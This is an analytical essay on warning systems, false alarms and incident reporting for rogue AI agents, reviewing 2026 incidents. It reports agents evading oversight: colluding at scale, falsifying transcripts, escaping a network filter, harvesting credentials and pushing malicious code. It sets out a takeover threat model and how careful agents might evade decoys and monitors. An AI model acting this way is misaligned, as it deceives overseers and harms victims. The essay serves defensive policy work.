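If people act on a warning and nothing happens, they may never learn whether they prevented an attack or whether none was coming. An adversary can also change its plans for its own reasons. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, so warnings that were accurate when issued seemed false. Grabo blames the resulting disbelief for why the French and Dutch didn't alert their forces before the attack on May 10, 1940. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 may have been similar.

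Successful responses can badly distort an organization's record by making real alerts look false. Suppose that 8 of 100 alerts are real and that a quick response stops 6 of the 8 before they do visible damage. A reviewer who counts only visible damage will conclude that 98 of the alerts were false, and may raise the threshold as a result. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures, and proposes a more detailed classification.

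A fairer way to review a warning is to check whether the danger it described existed at the time, for instance whether the agents had stored working credentials. Unlike historians of 1973, AI developers can also re-run the agents in a simulation from just before the intervention to see what the agents would have done next, much as Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5. The result would still be uncertain, because agents can behave differently from one run to the next and may notice that they are in a simulation.

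### Testing the system with artificial cases

Real threats are too rare to show whether a warning system works. Airports have the same problem with bombs, and many address it with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it, and gives the screener immediate feedback. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

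*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether the scores reflect screeners' ability to catch real items. It covers about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compares the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent better odds of catching the real item, which would raise a 79 percent chance to about 85 percent.

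This is good evidence that artificial cases can measure performance, but not that they improve it. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images. Screeners also caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so the scores overstated how well they detected real items. The study had no usable data on false alarms, which matter most when threats are rare.

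Some projected images are easier to spot because they look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 images from an airport, with and without the projected item. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. But the effect was small. They estimate that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent.

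An organization that watches for rogue agents could insert invented clusters of incidents into its records in the same way. Some would contain signs of coordination, and others would be harmless look-alikes, such as copies of one model making the same mistake. A few people outside the team would hold the list of artificial cases, so that they could step in before anyone suspended a model or alarmed an outside company. They would also remove the cases from the baseline afterwards. The organization would then score three things:

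- **Detection:** the share of artificial threats for which a warning reached someone with the authority to act. An alert that stayed in a queue counts as a miss.
- **Delay:** the time from the first inserted incident to that warning, compared with how fast a real threat might move.
- **False alarms:** the share of harmless look-alikes that led to a warning.

Small tests give only rough estimates of a team's accuracy. A team that catches 18 of 20 artificial threats has a hit rate of 90 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm. The airport study needed about 100 projected images per screener for even a moderately reliable score. A team that normally handles 11 alerts a year couldn't take on that many artificial ones, so it would have to test its performance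 as a whole rather than score each member, and let software screen most of the harmless cases.

Artificial cases can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no projected image may wrongly assume the bag is safe, and they recommend keeping covert tests as well. The equivalent for AI would be to have real agents coordinate in a sealed environment and check whether monitoring detects it. But people would have to instruct or train those agents to coordinate, and the collusion experiments showed how easily a detector can learn to recognize the instruction instead of the coordination. Airport testers also know what a gun looks like, but nobody has yet seen strategic coordination among AI agents. A high score would therefore show only that the team can find the kind of threat its testers imagined.

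## Whether constant rogue activity dulls or sharpens defenders

Incidents caused by real rogue agents can surprise the people who run the tests, unlike artificial test cases. Steady exposure to real incidents might train defenders better than any exercise, or it might teach them that such incidents never matter.

Some people expect constant rogue activity to dull defenders. They argue that analysts overlook threats they rarely find, that false alarms slow people's responses, and that organizations take each incident they survive as proof of safety. A dangerous group could also hide among the routine incidents. Others expect the activity to sharpen defenders because it supplies data for baselines, gives analysts practice, persuades managers to pay for security, forces companies to repair flaws, and exposes clumsy agents before capable ones arrive.

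Constant rogue activity could sharpen an organization's defenders in some ways and dull them in others. A company might get quicker at closing security holes while becoming less likely to suspect that several break-ins are connected.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

The best evidence for dulling comes from experiments on visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 display in 100 did. They also decided faster that there was nothing to find when tools were rare.

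Searchers miss even rarer items more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

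Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session, where half the cases were positive.

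*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change consistently. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

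A higher threshold makes some sense for a rare threat, but it is dangerous when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

Feedback can make the problem worse. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. An analyst who closes hundreds of rogue-agent cases and promptly learns that each was harmless gets similar feedback. But in some classification tasks without feedback, people who see fewer real examples of a category start to include borderline ones. An analyst who never learns how her cases turned out might likewise start to classify borderline cases as coordinated.

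Researchers have had limited success with remedies:

- *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, including pairing searchers and slowing them down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.
- *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if they get the chance.
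- Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time, and blamed most misses of the rarer targets on wandering attention.
- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

The easiest improvement for an incident team is probably to let analysts reopen cases they closed too quickly and to have a second person read a sample of closed cases.

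### From pictures to security alerts

Finding a tool in a picture takes seconds, while an analyst may spend hours on a cluster of incidents, so the picture task is closer to an analyst's first glance at an alert. In a 2018 experiment, the psychologists Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had volunteers sort email in which 20, 5 or 1 percent of the messages were malicious. The volunteers did worst at 1 percent.

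Research on professional security analysts relies mostly on their own accounts of their work. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers and interviewed 21 for their 2022 study, *99% False Positives*. Most of the excess alarms the practitioners described were technically correct but had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual program. The study is good evidence that analysts feel overloaded, but it didn't measure how many attacks they missed.

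OpenAI's staff had a similar explanation on June 27 because the agents they were investigating were taking a hacking test. The more often such an explanation is right, the less reason an analyst has to check whether it accounts for everything she has found.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

About three quarters of tornado warnings issued in the United States are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place, which creates a large natural experiment. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes caused 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch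 more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The study estimated that each 10-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of acting.

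People keeping count of false alarms can't be the whole explanation. About 65 percent of respondents thought false alarms almost never happened in their area, although in most places more than half of the warnings were false. Their beliefs about false alarms also didn't predict whether they acted. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution in interpreting their result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. But the average respondent's county had a false-alarm ratio of about 87 percent, and for roughly 30 percent of respondents every local warning had been false. So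 few respondents lived where warnings were reliable that the surveys could easily have missed an effect.

These studies suggest that frequent false alarms may lead to some deaths but don't make the public stop listening altogether. Analysts may be more vulnerable than the public because they see the same alert prove false week after week, while a resident hears only a few tornado warnings a year and barely notices how many were false. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was.

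How a warning is worded may matter more than how often it is wrong. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability, but that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness by the issuing agency can reduce skepticism. An incident team could apply both findings by including a probability in each warning and later explaining why a false one had seemed justified.

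### Near misses and false reassurance

Most of the 2026 incidents did little damage, and some stopped only because someone was alert or because, by chance, the agents failed to find something. People often draw the wrong lesson from such events. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organizations count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer, even when the calculated risk hasn't changed. In one experiment with a simulated Mars rover, they gave two groups the same failure data but told only one about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

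Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's reaction to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people who see it as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) take more precautions. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, stresses that these labels describe people's perceptions more than the events themselves, and that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring.

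When an AISI agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, the maintainer refused. A manager could cite this as proof that human review works, or ask how many other maintainers would have accepted the code.

A run of harmless incidents justifies some reassurance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain kind of incident has either a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of causing serious damage, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. After ten harmless incidents, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. But this reasoning applies to the eleventh incident only if it resembles the first ten. If the agents have become more capable or have begun working together, the earlier incidents provide little evidence about the next one.

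### How constant scanning helped defenders find worms

The internet has had constant malicious activity for decades. Infected computers and people looking for weak machines probe addresses across the network around the clock. In the early 2000s, researchers began using these probes to detect worms, programs that spread between computers on their own.

They used network telescopes, which are large blocks of internet addresses not assigned to any computer. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, almost everything that arrives comes from scanning, attacks or mistakes. The best-known telescope, at the University of California San Diego, covered about 1 in 256 addresses in the standard system of the time.

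Many worms chose their targets at random, so the telescope received a fair sample of their probes. If an infected machine sends ten random probes a second, a telescope of that size has a 95 percent chance of detecting it within about 77 seconds, or 765 probes. A telescope with only 256 addresses would need 58 days for the same chance. When the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001, researchers could follow its growth almost from the beginning.

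The data sometimes showed that an attack had been prepared in advance, as well as how it grew. In March 2004 the Witty worm reached about 110 machines in its first ten seconds, far too many for a single infected computer to have found by random scanning. Its author had evidently started with a list of targets or with machines already under control. A technical quirk can also distinguish one campaign from the rest. The Mirai malware of 2016 copied the target's address into a field that ordinary software fills with a random number, so researchers could tell its probes from others.

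Several conditions made this possible. The telescope monitored addresses with no normal activity, so researchers didn't have to separate hostile from legitimate traffic. Random scanning made a small sample representative, and constant background traffic supplied a baseline for each type of probe. Researchers could also capture a worm and take its code apart, so they knew within hours or days whether they had interpreted a surge correctly.

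Even so, network telescopes cannot detect an attacker who contacts only chosen victims, and detecting a worm may not leave time to stop it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached about 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The closest equivalent for rogue agents would be decoys, such as fake login credentials left where only an agent exceeding its task would use them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials that people had accidentally exposed, so decoys might well have caught some of them. But agents choose targets that suit their task rather than at random, so defenders couldn't estimate the total number of rogue agents by multiplying the number caught by a fixed factor. A careful group might also avoid anything that looked too convenient.

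### What defenders learned in 2026

OpenAI's behavior after the Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest example of defenders becoming more alert. In late June its on-call staff had let a test continue after finding that agents were communicating. In August the company announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got around a network filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. This was a larger response than it had made to the takeover of an internal service in early July, though the September escape was comparatively small.

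Anthropic, too, suspended outside hacking evaluations and some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI began writing rules that make coordination among agents a reason to escalate. US agencies published guidance on incident response in October and updated a federal reporting form in November.

Fear of another scandal and the arrival of more capable models probably explain some of this, so nobody can say how much the companies would have done without the summer's incidents. But according to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI executives had received a general warning about monitoring months earlier and added no safeguards. A concrete incident seems to have persuaded them after that warning failed to.

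Defenders' attention improved less for incidents that looked different. Anthropic responded sensibly to the Hugging Face intrusion by searching hacking exercises in July, but the search was aimed mainly at incidents of the same type. Claude's false homicide tip came from another kind of work, and Anthropic did not find it until 72 days later.

It is too early to say whether incidents in general now come to light faster. OpenAI disclosed the September escape within days but took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Recent incidents that are slow to be disclosed are not yet public, which can make recent disclosure look faster than it is. A fair comparison would take incidents from before and after July that are at least 90 days old, keep only those disclosed within 90 days, and compare the share of each group disclosed in the first 30.

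More attention doesn't guarantee better judgment. After months of reading about escaped agents, many people were quick to suspect rogue AI in November's outages, which seem to have had ordinary causes.

### Was Hugging Face the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the Hugging Face intrusion a major warning shot, meaning a failure alarming enough to reveal a larger danger in time to act. Speaking for herself, not METR, she also thinks it might be the last one.

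Cotra bases her argument on how quickly the behavior changed. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on long projects, made sacrifices for one another and tried to falsify their records. Cotra judged this to be more than halfway from the earlier cheating to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden group of their own on the company's computers. She expected frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027.

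Such a group could then weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer models as the company trained them. Last, it would take control of the company, and later of institutions that depended on the company's systems. Her six-month figure applied only to the first step.

She doubts there will be another clear warning because the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. They could have concealed much more if they had used the same techniques against human investigators. Companies might also play down what they find.

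The point about concealment is well supported, since the investigators discovered only on their second-to-last day that agents had altered some transcripts. The claim about distance is weaker, because nobody has a scale for measuring how far an incident is from a takeover, and two data points six months apart don't establish a trend. In addition, the July agents wanted to pass a test, and a much larger group with the same aim might still have no interest in lasting power.

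### The case for clumsy agents arriving first

According to an older argument, there will be many warnings. If many AI systems wanted to seize power, the first to try would be the one that most overestimated its chances, and it would probably fail publicly.

Suppose 1,000 hostile systems each need 10 years of preparation to have a good chance of success. Their estimates of the time needed average 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The most overconfident system would attack after about 3.5 years. With only 10 systems, the first attack would come after about 7 years, which is still too early to succeed.

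The model assumes that the systems make independent errors, but copies of one AI model might not. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face case were copies of the same research model. If 1,000 copies all made the same estimate, they would behave like one system, and on average none would attack early. Some copies' estimates would still differ because they had seen different information, but there could be far fewer independent attempts than agents.

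The argument also depends on people recognizing a failed attempt as a sign of danger. A feeble attack might persuade them that rogue AI is harmless, although a series of increasingly serious ones would be harder to dismiss.

### Do warnings change policy?

Skeptics doubt that even an unmistakable warning would be enough to make leaders act. Betts thought that leaders often reject correct estimates, and Schelling observed that people hesitate until they are sure the time has come. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent. It had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans when the White House proposed in 2021 to spend about $65 billion preparing for future pandemics, but Congress never funded most of it.

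The September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl accident are counterexamples. The attacks changed airport security around the world, and the accident set back nuclear power for decades. Both had visible victims and a cause that people soon agreed on. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 caused no known deaths, and people still argue about whether to blame the models or the companies that configured the tests. These incidents have changed how developers run tests, which is easier than changing whether they build more capable models.

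Leaving early defenses weak so that the first self-replicating agents cause enough alarm to prompt action would probably backfire, though some people would prefer it. If it emerged that someone could have prevented the harm and chose not to, the public would blame that person and learn little about AI.

### When each effect should dominate

Four conditions seem to decide whether frequent small incidents prepare people for a large one.

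| Condition | Sharpens defenders when | Dulls them when |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Analysts soon learn about misses as well as false alarms | Nearly every result confirms that nothing was wrong |
| Labelled outcomes | Someone establishes what caused each incident | Analysts close cases as "probably harmless" and move on |
| Resemblance | Large threats use the same methods as small ones | Large threats avoid whatever draws attention to small ones |
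| Spare capacity | Analysts have time to study closed cases | New alerts use up all their time |

Defenders partly control the feedback and labels they get. Developers hold transcripts and can re-run agents, so they can establish causes better than most security teams can. But public disclosures seldom give the full root cause, so outsiders learn much less from the same events. Real coordinated threats are also very rare, so almost all feedback will come from routine incidents unless testers add artificial threats.

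Practice on noisy incidents should make defenders better at stopping break-ins, but it might not make them better at noticing agents that quietly accumulate money and servers. An agent that breaks out of a test today uses many of the techniques that a more dangerous group would need, so fixing the flaws it exploits helps against both. A group trying to last, though, would have good reason to avoid the port sweeps and crashed servers that gave the July agents away.

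A small increase in alerts can leave defenders with no time to use what they have learned, even though they may have learned a great deal from earlier alerts. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and each alert takes 2 hours. With 45 alerts a week, it has 10 hours left to look for connections between old cases. With 55, it has no spare time and falls behind by 5 alerts a week, or 260 a year.

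## Reporting and analysis institutions

A team with time to look for connections between old cases still sees only the cases that reach it. Developers, cloud companies, victims, and police and intelligence agencies each hold part of the evidence. As of early December 2026, no institution appears to collect it from all of them.

### What current rules require

Governments and companies have created several duties and channels for reporting AI incidents since 2025.

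| Rule or agreement | What to report | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; a public safety agency in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
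| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Mainly among authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Companies that signed the code | 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential |
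| US agencies' October 2026 practices | Control incidents and near misses | Organizations that train or test advanced agents | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Among the agencies |
| US–China channel | "Incidents", without a definition | The two governments | None announced | Each other | Unknown |

California sets a high bar for what must be reported. Its definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. No known rogue-agent incident of 2026 injured anybody, so only deception could have triggered the duty to report. The agents that falsified their transcripts during the Hugging Face intrusion might qualify. The Anthropic model that filed 20 real visa applications with the State Department almost certainly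 wouldn't, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

Europe's Article 73 is broader, covering death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The draft guidance also includes indirect harm, as when a doctor acts on an AI system's faulty analysis, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). But Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the EU has postponed its main rules for these until December 2027 or later. The code of practice matters more for now because it covers the models behind most capable agents. Its deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved.

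A deadline of this kind does not speed up discovery. The police heard about Claude's false homicide tip 81 days after it arrived, and a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay by only 6 days.

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments and pressure. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these measures requires companies to report incidents. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told developers that notifying victims and repairing harm was "not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą*, citing Axios, reported that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

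Reporting requirements could soon change. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. Congress is also considering several bills. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would give reports a single federal destination but override some state reporting laws.

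Washington and Beijing may not yet have a direct channel for serious AI incidents. In September both governments said they had agreed "to establish" one, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed one among the aims of the talks, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But a government can share only what it knows, and developers have sometimes taken months to report a breach.

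### What no duty covers

The largest gap in reporting is near misses. California, New York and Article 73 require reports only when an incident meets their definitions of serious, and the EU code calls for near-miss data mainly when it relates to a serious incident. The American practices invite reports of near misses, but companies don't have to send them.

None of these rules requires cloud companies to report what they observe, such as one agent paying for another's server. They also don't make anyone responsible for comparing reports from different developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such sharing could support some comparison, but the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how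 the agreement is used are unclear.

The existing reporting forms are poorly suited to recording coordination. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the EU's draft guidance assumed each incident involved one system and one occurrence. Many small actions by several companies' agents could together pose a serious threat, even though no single company would have anything serious to report.

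Separate systems for safety and security would create another gap. The design framework in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harm that AI causes but not attacks on AI systems. This limit is sensible for a paper, but two agencies that divided their work in a similar way could each receive half of a case. The July intrusion, for example, was both a failure by OpenAI to control its agents and a break-in at Hugging Face.

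### What institutions in other fields have achieved

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. Pilots distrusted a reporting program run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them, so NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report within ten days, except for accidents and crimes. The system has received over two million reports, which is good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity persuade people to come forward, but weaker evidence that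 reports prevent crashes, since flying has become safer for many reasons.

Collecting reports of near misses also achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found 85 cases in records from roughly the previous three years in which a helicopter and an airliner had passed extremely close to each other there.

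The NTSB doesn't write or enforce safety rules, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend. Its work on the Boeing 737 rudder shows how independent experts can find a common cause. The board couldn't at first explain why a 737 crashed in Colorado in 1991. After another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and a third had rudder trouble in 1996 but landed safely, investigators traced all three incidents to a valve that could make the rudder move the wrong way. The third aircraft and its crew provided evidence that was missing from the two wrecks, and the board revised its finding on the 1991 crash in 2001. The work took years, however, and an AI company may train several new models in that time.

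PulseNet, a US network of public health laboratories, looks for common causes much faster. Since 1996 its members have recorded the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from sick people in a standard format, so software can match patients in different states who ate the same contaminated food. *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff et al., 2016) estimated that the network prevents about 270,000 illnesses a year and saves roughly $500 million, at a cost of about $7 million. These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without PulseNet, but few warning institutions have any estimate of their benefits. AI agents can change their behavior more easily than bacteria can change their genes, so matches between AI incidents would probably be less reliable.

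Cyber information-sharing centers rely more on goodwill. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), a review of a national exercise, found that participants valued such networks for being timely and familiar but thought they could be more useful. Participation can also collapse. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing.

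The United States created the National Counterterrorism Center in 2004 to combine the kind of evidence that the CIA and FBI had held separately before September 11. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit, and only a faulty bomb and the other people on board stopped him. His father had warned an American embassy five weeks earlier, and intelligence agencies had other clues. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 failures and concluded that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The center had access to much of the evidence, but nobody there was assigned to follow up each lead.

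After 1973, Israel created a small unit in military intelligence to argue against prevailing assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's papers go directly to senior decision makers. This would have helped Siman-Tov, the young officer whose superior didn't forward his warnings. But direct access doesn't guarantee that leaders will change their minds, and the unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

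### Proposals for AI

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor, independent of AI developers and of any single government. It would start with public evidence, such as shared conversations and internet records, and gain access to confidential data through government AI safety institutes. Cloud companies would share records under formal agreements. They consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable step and think philanthropists could pay for a first version now. They acknowledge that public evidence isn't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Such a monitor would be better suited to strategic warning than to stopping an attack.

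A May 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concentrates on cyberattacks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that detection should be a strategic priority because defenders can't contain or disrupt an agent they haven't found, and policymakers have almost no data on the threat. Attackers already divide their work among different companies' models, so one provider may see only a few harmless-looking requests. The report proposes several remedies:

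- Agents would carry verifiable identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure.
- Researchers would build decoy systems to attract and study hostile agents.
- Companies would use a common format for alerts about agents.
- An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would combine reports from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies, and coordinate the response.

The exchange would provide much of the missing comparison across companies. But because it focuses on attacks, it could miss an agent that files visa applications or quietly opens bank accounts without ever attacking a computer. A rogue agent might also have no identifier, or use one that belongs to its legitimate owner.

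METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what the agents were trying to do, whether they colluded or deceived anyone, and which parts of their training encouraged this behavior. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish basic facts.

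METR's Frontier Risk Report in May documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigating every incident would be impractical, so somebody would still have to choose which to pursue. The three proposals complement each other because they cover outside monitoring, sharing reports and investigating causes.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

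A voluntary reporting system misses links between incidents more often than it misses individual incidents. Suppose two linked incidents affect two companies chosen at random. A center that receives reports from 70 percent of companies would receive both reports only 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The figure could be lower if the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part.

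Companies have reason to fear reporting because, as Hoefer notes, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force that the Justice Department has formed to coordinate its AI cases.

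The White House task force took a more lenient approach in November, but accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described relief for companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed. The difference matters because the company that develops a rogue agent is usually not the company it harms.

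Aviation law offers a possible model for protecting incident reports without excusing harm. American law keeps the NTSB's reports on the causes of accidents out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use other evidence. Similarly, a court could exclude an AI incident report but admit the underlying logs. Companies that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

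In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favor combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. For rogue agents, mandatory reports could cover a short list of observable events, such as an agent entering an outside system or agents in separate runs exchanging messages. Vaguer concerns could go through a confidential voluntary channel, which should be open to individual employees. OpenAI now lets any employee flag misbehavior for public disclosure, but technical staff decide what to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. With an outside channel, the two employees who warned executives about monitoring could also have told someone outside the company.

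### Confidential or public reports

Publishing everything would give attackers instructions and expose private data, while complete secrecy would leave other defenders uninformed, as secrecy left Admiral Kimmel in 1941. Eurasia Review proposes confidential technical reports for authorities and affected companies, and public summaries of what happened and what the investigation couldn't establish. This division is reasonable if victims receive the details they need before their logs expire. The public summary should also say how many reports the center received and how many it dismissed, so outsiders can judge its false alarms.

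### One center or several

A single center would be the simplest place to compare reports. If companies were split equally among three centers that never exchanged records, both reports of a linked pair would reach the same center only a third of the time. But a single center can fail completely, and a government can influence it more easily than several.

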